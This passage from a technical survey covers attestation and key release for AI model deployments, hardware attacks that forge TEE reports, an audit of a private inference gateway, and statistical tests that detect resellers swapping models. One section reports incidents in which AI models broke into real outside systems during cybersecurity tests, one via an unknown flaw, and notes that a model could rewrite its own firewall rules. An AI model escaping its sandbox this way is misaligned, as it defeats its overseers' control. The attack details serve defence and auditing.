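Signing every record in hardware would be slow, so the software creates a signing key inside the TEE and the hardware attests that key once. The key then signs the later records. In one of the paper's applications, hardware signatures and hashing added 0.07 to 0.13% to the running time, and the internal key cut this to between 0.003 and 0.005%. These percentages are small partly because the running time includes the 8.6 seconds a second model spends checking each answer for leaks. But the added time was also small in absolute terms in another application, at 6 to 11 milliseconds per participant with hardware signatures and about half a millisecond with the internal key.

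Duddu and He's record includes the system prompt, which can stay secret if its owner publishes a hash for verifiers to compare. The PAL\*M record covers the system prompt only if the operator treats it as part of the question, and it has no field for sampling settings. An operator who could change the temperature while the service is running would still produce a record with all the right hashes. The verifier has to check the measured code to find out whether the operator can do that.

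PAL\*M can also sign records of other operations, including compression. The software hashes the original and compressed models and attests that a particular method produced the second from the first. For Llama-3.1-8B, this increased the compression time from 774 to 813 seconds. A customer who has agreed to a cheaper, compressed version could use this record to confirm that it was made from the model named in the contract.

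These records don't replace the check before the connection, because the customer receives them only after sending the prompt. Their format also isn't standardized yet. An Internet-Draft by Sharif proposes one scheme that signs the weights, ties a signing key to a particular running model, and signs each output.

### Which settings the measurement covers

The weights are one part of the deployment configuration. Whether the launch measurement covers the other parts depends on where the operator stores them. It covers anything in the launch image or on the kernel command line, and also any file whose hash is stored there, provided that measured software checks the file. The usual result for each setting is as follows:

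| Setting | Does the launch measurement cover it? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Container image (the packaged serving software) | Only if the launch image fixes its hash | The operator starts a different container |
| Start-up flags | Kernel flags, yes; the serving software's flags, only if a measured file fixes them | A flag selects lower precision or a shorter context |
| Chat template | Yes, if it is in the same hash tree as the weights | A flag or a request replaces it |
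| System prompt | Usually not, because it often arrives with each request | The operator adds a hidden instruction |
| Logging | Yes, if the settings are in a measured file | The approved settings allow logging |
| Debug mode | Yes, the chip reports it | The flag doesn't cover debugging tools inside the image |
| Remote login | The login software, yes; the login key, often not | Somebody has a key |
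| Network access | Rules inside the virtual machine, if the image contains them | The host's own network rules lie outside the measurement |

Attestation is easy to get wrong for containers. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes the problem in the company's own version of Kubernetes, the software many companies use to start containers across a group of machines. The launch measurement covers the program that starts the containers but not the containers themselves, since nobody knows at launch which ones the machine will run. Two groups of containers on the same machine therefore produce identical reports, even if one is the approved model server and the other copies prompts to a file. To tell them apart, a measured component has to determine what each container is running and add that to the report as caller's data.

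Customers also have to find out what each provider's attestation covers. Phala, which operates attested AI services, notes that some providers protect their model files with dm-verity while others offer evidence only about a router or the GPU. Client software can handle some of these differences for the customer. One open-source client, teep, checks the container images and the deployment configuration against public logs, and blocks the request if any check it enforces fails.

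### What an audit of a private gateway found

Bednar's *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* reports on an August 2026 audit of a service that had put many of these ideas into practice. Venice, a company that sells access to AI models, offers a mode in which a program on the customer's computer encrypts each prompt to a key inside a TEE. Bednar, a software developer who wrote one of the open-source programs customers can use for this, spent a few days testing what the service's evidence proved.

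The encrypted prompt passes through Venice's systems to a gateway that Phala operates on Intel hardware. The gateway decrypts it and forwards it to a router, which sends it to a machine with GPUs. The customer directly checks only the gateway. The gateway's code is supposed to check the next machine's attestation, and the customer can rely on this because the gateway's own evidence covers that code. The gateway also signs a receipt containing a hash of the next machine's evidence. Bednar downloaded that evidence and verified it against Intel's certificates.

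The signatures were valid, but they left a lot unverified. In a post on the social network Nostr, Juraj (2026) lists the gaps and singles out two that could expose prompts. First, the gateway's boot script can install a login key with full administrator rights, and the attestation doesn't show whether it did, because the key is an encrypted setting. Anyone with that key could read every prompt. Second, nobody had measured the serving software on the GPU machine, so it could log prompts without changing any of the evidence.

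The gateway also forwarded prompts even when the next machine failed verification. It had an option to refuse, but this was turned off on Venice's route, so the gateway only recorded the failure in the receipt. When Bednar tried to turn the option on from the client's side, Venice's interface rejected the request.

Other gaps made the evidence harder to interpret. The gateway compiled its program at start-up from a known version of the source code, but it used stored files that the measurement didn't cover. The report therefore identified the source code but not the program that ran. The operating system was a development version with remote login enabled, and it hadn't been published, so outsiders couldn't rebuild it to check the measurement. The gateway also didn't disclose the nonce it had sent to the next machine, so a customer couldn't rule out that the machine's evidence was old.

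The measurement covered the logging settings, but those settings allowed public logs and error messages that could include fragments of failed requests. Venice tells developers to check that the nonce matches, that debug mode is off and that the attestation is valid. None of these checks would reveal a login key, the logging settings or the unmeasured software on the GPU machine.

Bednar concludes that Venice can't read the prompts in this mode, but that Phala could if somebody had installed a login key or if the GPU machine's software kept logs. He found no sign that either had happened. He still considers the service much better than a promise not to log. That seems right, because an attacker would need access to particular machines. But the evidence doesn't support the broader claim of private inference or show which weights produced the answer. A separate project by Andrew Miller, which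 tests about 20 such services daily, also found that Venice's attestation covers only parts of the path.

### When a declared setting is false

A setting can also be wrong without anybody trying to hide it. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, all built by the same outside company, the model had to find a hidden piece of text on a target machine. The model was told in all four prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

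An earlier account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company noticed the connection until Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs in July. That review missed the fourth incident, which happened in January and was discovered in August. Anthropic wrote that checking every path to the internet before the tests and watching the logs live would have helped expose the problem sooner.

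We can only infer whether attestation would have helped. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) places the misconfiguration inside the outside company's test environment, so a measurement could in principle have covered it. If each test machine had been a confidential virtual machine with its firewall rules in the measured image, Anthropic could have calculated a reference value from an image that blocks all outside connections. A machine with open rules would have produced a different measurement, and Anthropic could have refused to start the test. Blocking rules inside the virtual machine would also have stopped the traffic if the host's network was open.

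The check would have missed the problem in several plausible cases. If Anthropic had taken its reference value from the outside company's image, rules that allowed outside connections would have matched, and someone would have had to read them to notice. The measurement would also have matched if the connection ran through an unmeasured part of the environment, such as another machine in the exercise. And a model with administrator rights on its own machine could have rewritten the firewall rules after launch, so the rules would have to be on a machine the model doesn't control. Trying to open an outside connection from every test machine just before the run would have taken much less work, and would have shown whether the network was open at that moment.

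In OpenAI's incident, the models reached Hugging Face by exploiting an unknown flaw, so a measured network policy would probably have matched its reference value before and after the escape. OPAQUE (2026), which sells confidential computing, cited the incident to argue that a documented sandbox configuration doesn't prove which controls stayed in force. It announced TRACE, a shared format for recording what software ran, which policies governed it and which tools an AI agent used. Records made during a run could capture changes that a launch measurement misses, but only if the model can't bypass the component that writes them.

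### Releasing the key only to approved software

In all of these cases, someone has to check the evidence and refuse to continue if it fails the check. Key release builds this step into the service, because the machine can't decrypt the weights until it passes.

Confidential AI gives the example of a company that has spent millions of dollars on training a model and wants a customer to run it on the customer's own machines. With key release, the company hands over only an encrypted copy, and the process then runs as follows:

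1. The company gives the decryption key and a policy to a key broker, which in Confidential AI's design itself runs in a confidential virtual machine. The policy lists the software that may receive the key.
2. The customer's machine asks for the key, and the broker sends it a nonce.
3. The machine returns signed evidence that contains the nonce, the measurement of its software and a commitment to a temporary public key it has just created.
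4. The broker verifies the evidence much as a user's program would, and compares the measurement with the policy.
5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it. This blocks relay attacks, as the connection key does for a user's program.
6. The machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and starts the service.

If the customer starts different software, or the same container with different flags, the broker does not release the key. This can be combined with Modelwrap, since encryption keeps the weights secret and Modelwrap's hash tree detects changes to them. dstack, the open-source framework that Venice's gateway uses, has a similar key service. According to *Verifying TEE Applications*, the service issues a key only after the attested software matches a digest registered in advance.

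Key release would let a developer keep access to a model interface-only even when the model runs on someone else's premises. The developer also keeps some of the control it would lose by publishing the weights, because it can refuse to renew a key. Key release protects users less, since the developer writes the policy and may approve software that logs prompts. It also can't prevent an operator from running a public model on unapproved software, because anyone can download those weights without a key. Users of both public and key-protected models still need to check the attestation themselves.

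### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed open standard for key release. The manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and states which software measurements and hardware evidence the broker should accept. The developer and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the broker must be told in advance which manifest to trust. Otherwise an attacker could write a permissive policy, sign it and send it with the request.

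The standard also requires the machine to renew its authorization at set intervals. If it doesn't, its software must stop serving the model and erase the key. The developer can therefore revoke access by refusing a renewal. Disconnecting the machine from the network to avoid the refusal would have the same effect, because the machine would miss the renewal.

Withdrawal is the weak point because the machine already holds the weights in readable form. It works only if the approved software carries out the erasure and the customer can't slow down the clock. Siddique notes that a change of state in a Python program doesn't prove that the key is gone from memory.

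Siddique ran the public example with two requests. The broker released the key for the first, which had an approved measurement, and refused the second, whose measurement wasn't in the manifest. Neither request involved a real TEE. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports that the example runs the broker and the model server in one ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key.

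The release also includes 91 test cases, in four levels. They cover the manifest's signatures, the decision to release a key, the rules for a running service and the records that link a modified model to its original. The reference code passed all 91, which shows that it follows the rules in these cases and makes it useful to programmers who want to write their own version. But the certificates behind the test evidence were synthetic, and the tests skip the cryptographic check of the GPU's report. Siddique calls the run a self-test, not independent certification.

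OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. That is better evidence that the protocol works on real hardware, though the claim comes from the company that designed the protocol. A developer who wants to rely on the standard would have to repeat the test on the machines that will hold the weights.

However many cases pass, the approved software could still export the weights, or an attacker could sign the evidence with a key extracted from a chip.

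## How attestation can be forged, bypassed or misread

A key broker hands over a model's decryption key to any machine that presents the approved measurement under a valid signature. Someone who has the signing key of a genuine chip can write the approved measurement into a report and sign it on an ordinary computer. A user's program would accept the same forged report and send its prompts. Researchers have attacked both AMD and Intel machines and extracted keys that allow this forgery.

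### Forging reports with AMD's root secret

Before SEV-SNP, AMD's confidential machines signed reports with a per-chip key that did not change with the firmware. An operator could reinstall an old release with a known flaw, use the flaw to extract the key, and sign reports that named the newest release.

For SEV-SNP, AMD tied the key to the firmware version. Each chip has a secret number, the root seed, stored in fuses on the chip. At start-up, code in the chip's read-only memory hashes the root seed again and again:

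$$s_{255} = \text{root seed}, \qquad s_{i-1} = H(s_i)$$

Firmware with security version $v$ receives a value derived from $s_v$. Version 24 is therefore 231 hashes from the root seed, and version 20 is 235. Someone who breaks into version 20 would have to run the hash function backwards four times to reach the value for version 24, which is infeasible. Hashing forwards is easy, and AMD uses this so that an updated machine can still sign reports under an older version. The chip repeats the procedure for each layer of firmware and derives the signing key from the result.

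SEV-SNP attestation depends on the root seed staying secret. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the seed from EPYC Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP, using only software. The attacker needs full control of the host's software and the ability to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard, which a server's remote management controller can allow. A host operator normally has both.

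The attack has two stages. In the first, MilanLaunchy, Shen and Qin used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the Secure Processor. The flaw is in code that no update can change, and Milan machines can't block a downgrade to the old firmware that exposes it. AMD had responded in 2021 by raising the version number, so that an attacker on the old firmware would get only an old key. Shen and Qin consider that fix effective against MilanLaunchy when it is used without the second stage.

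The second stage, BadFuse, defeats the fix. AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses that hold the root seed, but not from writing to the chip's security fuses. Shen and Qin found two ways to recover the seed through this gap. With the seed, they could sign reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD hadn't released.

AMD received a report of MilanLaunchy on January 6, 2026, and one of BadFuse on April 8. On April 29 it replied that BadFuse needed no action, because an attacker must first use MilanLaunchy, which relies on a known vulnerability. AMD's May 12 bulletin, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), describes MilanLaunchy as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that doesn't work on modern firmware. The bulletin doesn't mention the root seed.

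This answer is adequate only if users can trust the operator to keep the firmware current, and SEV-SNP assumes they can't. An operator could install the old release once, take the seed and return to the current release, and no later report would reveal it. Requiring a minimum firmware version, the usual defense against known flaws, doesn't help against someone who can sign reports for every version. A cautious verifier can still refuse all Milan chips, because AMD certifies each processor family through a separate intermediate key, but that would exclude many machines run by honest operators.

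AMD's two newer generations include an extra check that stops MilanLaunchy. Shen and Qin demonstrated the fuse weakness only on Milan, so whether newer chips share it is unknown. To exploit it on those chips, an attacker would first need another way to run code on the Secure Processor. In 2021 Buhren and colleagues had already extracted such seeds by disturbing the chip's power supply, but they needed physical access to the machine.

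### Reading encrypted memory from the outside

A confidential machine encrypts data as it leaves the processor for the memory modules. The encryption depends on the memory address, so the same data produces different ciphertext at different addresses. It doesn't depend on anything that changes over time, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext while the machine uses the same key.

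Suppose a program stores the bits of a secret one after another at a single address, and someone watching the connection to the memory sees the ciphertexts 9f, 9f, 3c and 9f. The watcher can't decrypt them but can tell that the third bit differs from the others. If the watcher also learns that a 0 appears as 9f, the secret bits must be 0, 0, 1, 0.

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an older system that protects parts of programs, originally prevented this by encrypting memory with a value that changed with every write. That version supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, far too little for a large language model. Intel dropped the changing value on servers and raised the limit to a terabyte.

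In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) exploited the change with an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and let them record the traffic. They built it for less than $1,000 from second-hand equipment, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system.

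On Intel machines, the software that signs attestation quotes runs in encrypted main memory. Chuang and colleagues watched one signing operation and recovered the key that Intel certifies for that machine, which had the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest trust level. They could then sign TDX quotes with any contents, on any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives the time needed as about 15 minutes.

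AMD's attestation key stays inside the Secure Processor, so the interposer didn't expose it. The researchers instead took signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran in a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors. Those processors have ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory but doesn't hide the signals on the memory connection. An AI server in such a virtual machine also keeps the private key for its users' connections in memory, and an attacker who stole that key could impersonate the server.

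Chuang and colleagues also bypassed GPU attestation without breaking an NVIDIA chip. Once they could forge the Intel quote, users had no assurance that approved software was checking which GPU was in use. The researchers presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and passed the check while a language-model chat interface ran with no protection. They did this to applications built on dstack, the framework that Venice's gateway uses.

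Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, goes further and interferes with memory traffic. The device costs under 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. It makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can save encrypted data and put it back later. The processor accepts the old data as current because the ciphertext is still valid for that address. According to Intel, the researchers could read and write SGX-protected memory at will, and such access can be used to attack attestation keys. AMD's start-up check for duplicate addresses doesn't catch the device, because the duplication begins after the check.

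Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) notes that Battering RAM affected only third-generation Xeon processors with the older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail extends to three newer generations with DDR5. Intel recommends an integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors for extra protection against duplicated addresses, but that mode wouldn't stop a device that only observes memory traffic.

### Attacks from the host's software

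Other attacks work from the host's software, through the jobs that the hypervisor still does for a confidential virtual machine, such as delivering interrupts (signals that make a processor pause its work) and assigning memory. Shen and Qin survey those on AMD machines:

| Attack | Weakness | Result | Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heckler and WeSee | The host can send false interrupts | The protected system's own responses to them compromise it | Optional limits on interrupts |
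| Ciphertext side channels | The host can watch encrypted memory change | Secret data leaks, including inputs to neural networks | Ciphertext hiding on newer chips |
| CacheWarp | A processor instruction behaves incorrectly | The attacker restores old data inside the virtual machine | Microcode update |
| EntrySign | The processor checks microcode signatures badly | An administrator loads malicious microcode | Microcode update |
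| RMPocalypse | The table of memory ownership is exposed during set-up | The host corrupts protected memory | Firmware update |
| BadAML | The launch measurement leaves out certain hardware-description tables | The host runs its own code in the protected kernel | Stricter separation inside the virtual machine |

Several of these flaws affected current hardware. *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, from the server maker Thomas-Krenn, lists three generations of EPYC processors affected by the memory-ownership flaw, which AMD disclosed in October 2025. Researchers published two further attacks on SEV-SNP in 2026. BadAML differs from the others because it exploits a gap in what the measurement covers, so the host's code runs inside the machine even though the launch digest matches the reference value.

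AMD's updates for the firmware and microcode flaws raise the security version number, so they protect a remote user only if the user's program also raises the minimum version it accepts. New firmware doesn't prove that a particular fix is active. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's latest report format therefore lists the mitigations that were active when the virtual machine launched and those active now. For the microcode flaw, AMD also issued firmware that lets a virtual machine confirm the fix through its attestation report.

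A program should also check the options that are off by default. For example, the launch policy in an AMD report can require ciphertext hiding. No setting removes every side channel. Asad and colleagues point out that the host can still observe when the virtual machine pauses and how long its operations take.

### Who counts as an attacker

Intel and AMD treat physical attacks differently from software attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel takes the same position and didn't assign the earlier memory attacks an entry in the public list of vulnerabilities. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that no microcode update could fix the encryption on existing processors.

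AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack on the Secure Processor that needs physical access. AMD called the attack outside its threat model but still released firmware against it in December 2025.

The manufacturers' position requires customers to trust a cloud company in one role and distrust it in another. Asad and colleagues point out that the same company usually owns the hardware and runs the hypervisor, and that SEV-SNP's security depends on trusting it only as the physical host. This makes sense for a large data center, because a stolen administrator password gives an intruder control of many servers at once, while an interposer requires someone to open a particular machine in a guarded building.

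Chuang and colleagues object that many services adopt TEEs so that customers don't have to trust the operator. Some cryptocurrency networks let anyone join with a home server if its attestation passes. The researchers broke the guarantees of BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions and processes millions of dollars a month. A dishonest operator could extract secret settings and trade ahead of users without detection.

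Physical attacks are a serious concern when attestation controls the release of decryption keys for AI models. A developer that sends encrypted weights to a customer's premises relies on the hardware to keep the customer from copying them, but the customer has physical access to that hardware. With a forged attestation quote, the customer could obtain the decryption key on an unprotected computer. A $1,000 attack device costs far less than training a leading model, which takes millions of dollars. A physical attack is also possible when a user sends prompts to a large cloud company, but it is much less likely.

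### Proving where a machine is

An ordinary attestation report contains no evidence of where the processor is. Two kinds of proposal would add such evidence, and both require the user to trust another party.

*Proof of Cloud* combines the TEE's report with a signed record from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that measures the boot separately and has a certificate issued by the cloud provider. A dishonest operator could run the service at home and forward only the TPM requests to an honest machine in the cloud, which *Proof of Cloud* calls a mix-and-match attack. The design therefore compares the boot measurements shared by both records. When a customer rents a whole server, the TEE's report must also contain a hash of the TPM's signing key, and that key works only with the approved host software.

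This design requires trusting the data-center provider to protect the machines physically and issue honest certificates. *Proof of Cloud* argues that a provider would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain from tampering with its own servers. That is a reasonable argument about a company's interests, but it doesn't cover an employee acting alone or a provider under government orders. If the provider also runs a virtual TPM in software, no separate chip protects the link, so it depends on the provider's honesty.

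The security proof in *Proof of Cloud* also assumes that the attacker can't forge the processor's signature. Someone who used TEE.fail to extract a key from their own machine could forge one and copy the honest machine's measurements into the forgery. A verifier would therefore benefit from also checking the identity of the individual processor.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) relies entirely on the processor's identity to prove that a server belongs to a particular organization. The organization, such as a cloud company or a bank, reads the unique number of each of its processors and signs a certificate containing that number. The user's program does the usual attestation checks, then checks that the number in the chip maker's evidence matches the one in the organization's certificate. An attacker can't pass off a server at home as one of the organization's, even with an extracted key, because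 the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the processor it came from.

The comparison added about 5 milliseconds to verification. Sakurai cites 300 to 550 milliseconds for obtaining a TPM record. The comparison also helps against diversion, in which an attacker steers a connection to a different machine that runs the same approved software and so produces the same measurement. The attacker gains something only if they can physically reach the second machine, and a machine they could reach wouldn't have a certificate.

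Users of *TEE Anchor* have to trust the physical security and purchasing of the organization that certifies its own servers. Sakurai leaves out attackers who can reach those machines. The organization also has to withdraw a server's certificate when it sells the server, which it can do without waiting for the chip maker. It could also certify a processor whose key an attacker extracted before the purchase. Sakurai suggests resetting this key information when the server is installed.

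Sakurai also assumes that attestation reveals any known break of the firmware, but the Milan extraction lets an attacker sign a report for current firmware. An administrator at a certified cloud company could carry out the extraction from a keyboard and the certificate would remain valid, so proof of location can't restore trust in those processors.

Chip makers and other groups have comparable schemes. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), an Internet-Draft from Intel, defines a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project despite its name, keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Its members may inspect machines in person, and a majority must approve each addition, so users trust the group instead of a single company. *Flashbots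 attestation verification now supports Google Cloud 'provenance checks'* announces a working check for machines in Google's cloud and states that users must trust the hosting provider.

These proofs would help someone who uses a small AI company's service and wants to confirm that it runs in a major cloud. They do little for a developer whose weights are in a customer's own building, because the customer would be vouching for the machine. That developer would need someone else to guard the hardware, as in the isolated data centers designed for national security.

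### Drawing the wrong conclusion from a genuine report

Users can misjudge what a valid report proves. For example, a fresh nonce doesn't rule out an earlier break-in. Asad and colleagues describe an attacker who breaks into the approved software before it requests a report and can then make it commit to a connection key the attacker chose. The chip signs a report with a fresh nonce and the right measurement, but the wrong key.

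When a service gives many users the same saved attestation report, that report may be out of date. In *C8s* (2026), a design for running groups of containers in confidential virtual machines, the client checks the entry server's attestation against a signed list of approved software and a "freshness beacon", which guards against old evidence. As with AEGIS, the client does this before it trusts the encrypted connection, because a prompt can't be recalled once it has been sent.

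*C8s* enforces the same order inside the service. A container receives the certificate it needs to talk to the other containers, and any decryption keys, only after it passes attestation.

Users can also mistake a valid signature for approval of the software. The forum post on TEE.fail reports that the researchers produced a quote with nonsensical measurements that still verified as "UpToDate". That status describes the processor and its firmware. A program that checked the status but didn't compare the measurements with a reference value would have accepted the forgery. The comparison adds little assurance if the operator supplied the reference value and nobody has audited the software it identifies.

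Even when an attestation matches an audited release, it shows only which code is running, so a server with a flaw like the one in Private Cloud Compute would still pass. Finding out how the service behaves requires reading the code or testing its answers.

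## Testing a deployment by its answers

Anyone with an account can test a service's answers, whether or not its operator offers attestation. The user compares them with answers from a copy of the model on a trusted machine or from the developer's own interface. Because sampling is random, the user has to collect many answers from each source and work out whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

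### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin send the same prompts with the same settings to the service and a trusted copy of the model, and collect several answers from each. If both run the same model, the service's answers should resemble the copy's answers as much as the copy's answers resemble each other.

Let $P$ be the distribution of the copy's answers and $Q$ that of the service's. The similarity $k(y,y')$ of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

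$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

In words, it is the average similarity within the copy's answers, plus the average similarity within the service's answers, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups. It is zero when the two distributions are the same.

Suppose the copy writes "the cat sat down" and "the cat sat still", while the service writes "a dog sat down" and "a dog ran off". The copy's answers agree in three positions and the service's in two. The four pairs with one answer from each agree in 2, 0, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 0.75. The statistic is $3 + 2 - 2 \times 0.75 = 3.5$.

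To judge whether 3.5 is large, the user shuffles the answers between the groups and recalculates. The other two ways to split these four answers in half give $-1$ and $-2.5$, so the real split gives the largest value, but a real test needs many more answers. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as large as the real one. If it is below 5%, the user usually rejects the claim that the models are the same.

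Gao and colleagues collected 250 answers from each side of the comparison, ten for each of 25 prompts. The test's median power, meaning its chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against watermarked models and versions with lower numerical precision. In summer 2024 they tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same statistic to agents by comparing which tools the model chooses.

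A difference in answers doesn't prove that the provider swapped the model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that the MMD test flagged one service every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. When they put the space back, the test flagged the service only about a fifth of the time.

In their own test, the user sends each prompt to the service once and has the trusted copy answer it 100 times. For every token in an answer, the copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely. The answer's score is the average logarithm of the chosen tokens' ranks, so unusual wording gives a high score. The user then finds the share of the copy's 100 answers that score lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random.

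If the service runs the same model, that share, $r$, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far the results of $n$ prompts, sorted from the smallest, $r_1$, to the largest, $r_n$, are from an even spread:

$$\left(r_1 - \frac{0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \left(r_2 - \frac{1.5}{n}\right)^2 + \dots + \left(r_n - \frac{n-0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

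With four prompts, shares of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give about 0.02. Shares of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give about 0.61, because the service repeatedly produces words to which the copy assigns low probability.

Zhu and colleagues gave their rank test and the MMD test 100 requests each, varied the share of answers that came from the wrong model, and averaged the power over all shares. Against a 4-bit version of Gemma 2 9B, the rank test averaged 0.39 and the MMD test 0.21. The rank test averaged at least 0.85 when the provider had added a hidden prompt that removes the model's restrictions. Both tests averaged below 0.1 against 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, so they would almost always miss that change.

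The rank test also requires the weights, which limits it to open models. For a closed model, the user can still run the MMD test with answers from the developer's interface. Both tests evaluate a collection of answers. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts them with tests that use the sampling seed and can check an individual answer.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

A fingerprint test looks for answers that are typical of one model. Asking a model its name is unreliable because a system prompt can give it another one. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about obscure facts instead. The facts can't be too common, because most models know those, or too obscure, because a model's answers then vary from one attempt to the next. A suitable question is one that the target model answers the same way every time and other models often answer differently. One of the questions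 for GPT-5.4 was the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, which the model gave as 126°C. A wrong answer works equally well if the model repeats it reliably.

The auditor asks the official model to propose such facts, queries it again under different settings, and keeps the questions with stable answers. The auditor can also drop questions that a cheap model answers the same way. A final run of the official model measures how often it contradicts its own stored answers. The auditor then puts the questions to the suspect service and counts the mismatches $k$ among $n$ usable answers. The p-value is

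$$p = \Pr(X \ge k), \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(n, p_0)$$

where $p_0$ is a cautious upper estimate of the official model's own rate of mismatches. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, that rate was 1.3% over 224 questions, which makes $p_0$ about 4.4%. The test therefore flags a service with 16 or more mismatches. One reseller's answers differed on 13.4% of the questions, or about 30.

Fang and colleagues tried every pairing of 16 hosted models. The test detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price tier, and it flagged none of the 16 services that ran the advertised model. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about 67 cents once the questions have been prepared. The test flagged 12 of 42 model offerings on 11 reseller platforms, and ten of these were advertised as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

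The method also tolerates ordinary differences between deployments. When the researchers changed the system prompt, temperature and added documents on honest services, the MMD test wrongly flagged 29 of 30 cases and their own test flagged none. The researchers designed one of the competing tests and adapted the other, but a test of exact wording would naturally be sensitive to such changes. This tolerance is a drawback for a customer who paid for full precision, because the main test flagged none of nine lower-precision deployments.

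The stored answers also go out of date. Six months after the first measurement, the official GLM-5 service contradicted its original answers 16.5% of the time, up from 4.2%, so an auditor who had not refreshed the questions would have accused honest resellers.

### The 2025 audit of the tests

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined the methods then available from the point of view of a provider who wants to cheat.

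| Method | Result | What a dishonest provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the models' writing styles | About 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, at telling original models from 8-bit versions | Serve a lower-precision version |
| Asking the model what it is | Answers named the model family but not its size or precision | Add a system prompt with another identity |
| MMD test | Power fell to about 5% when a fifth of the answers came from an 8-bit version | Mix the two models |
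| Benchmark scores | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% in 8 bits | Recognize the benchmark and answer it with the real model |
| Comparing log-probabilities | The strongest signal, though the values also varied with hardware and software | Stop returning them |

A test with 5% power is no better than chance, since it flags an honest service 5% of the time too. Cai and colleagues also turned off random sampling and compared 100 answers from several providers with answers from their own copies. None matched exactly, so a user can't treat different wording as evidence of fraud.

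Results on detecting lower-precision models are somewhat inconsistent. Gao and colleagues detected 8-bit versions fairly well with 250 answers from each side, but Cai and colleagues found a power below 0.2 for smaller models. The models and settings differed, so neither figure reliably predicts how well a test will work on another service. This difference in results is a good reason to try a test on a known substitute before relying on it.

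Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method available to users works reliably against a determined provider, and turned to trusted execution environments (TEEs). Attestation covers the software that handles every request, so mixing models or recognizing test questions would not help a dishonest provider unless the approved software allows it. The user then relies on the chip maker instead of the provider's honesty. In their test of Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA H100, protection reduced output by 2.9% with 64 requests at once and by 15.4% with a single request. They considered adoption by providers the main obstacle. Tests of the answers remain useful because most providers still offer no attestation, and someone with a chip's key can forge it.

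### Twenty relays in October 2026

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tested 20 relays, services that resell access to models. Each offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price and ten charged the same or more. The researchers found the relays through chatbot recommendations, community lists and web searches, and included only those that had an English interface and accepted payment by card or PayPal.

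For each model, they chose 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and cheaper models often got wrong. They asked each question five times through the relay and five times through the official interface, usually on the same day, and compared the accuracy. They flagged a relay if the difference was statistically significant, or if it was large and close to significant.

| | Low price | Same or higher price |
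|---|---|---|
| Relays flagged in the first round | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Relays flagged in the second round | 6 of 9 | 2 of 10 |

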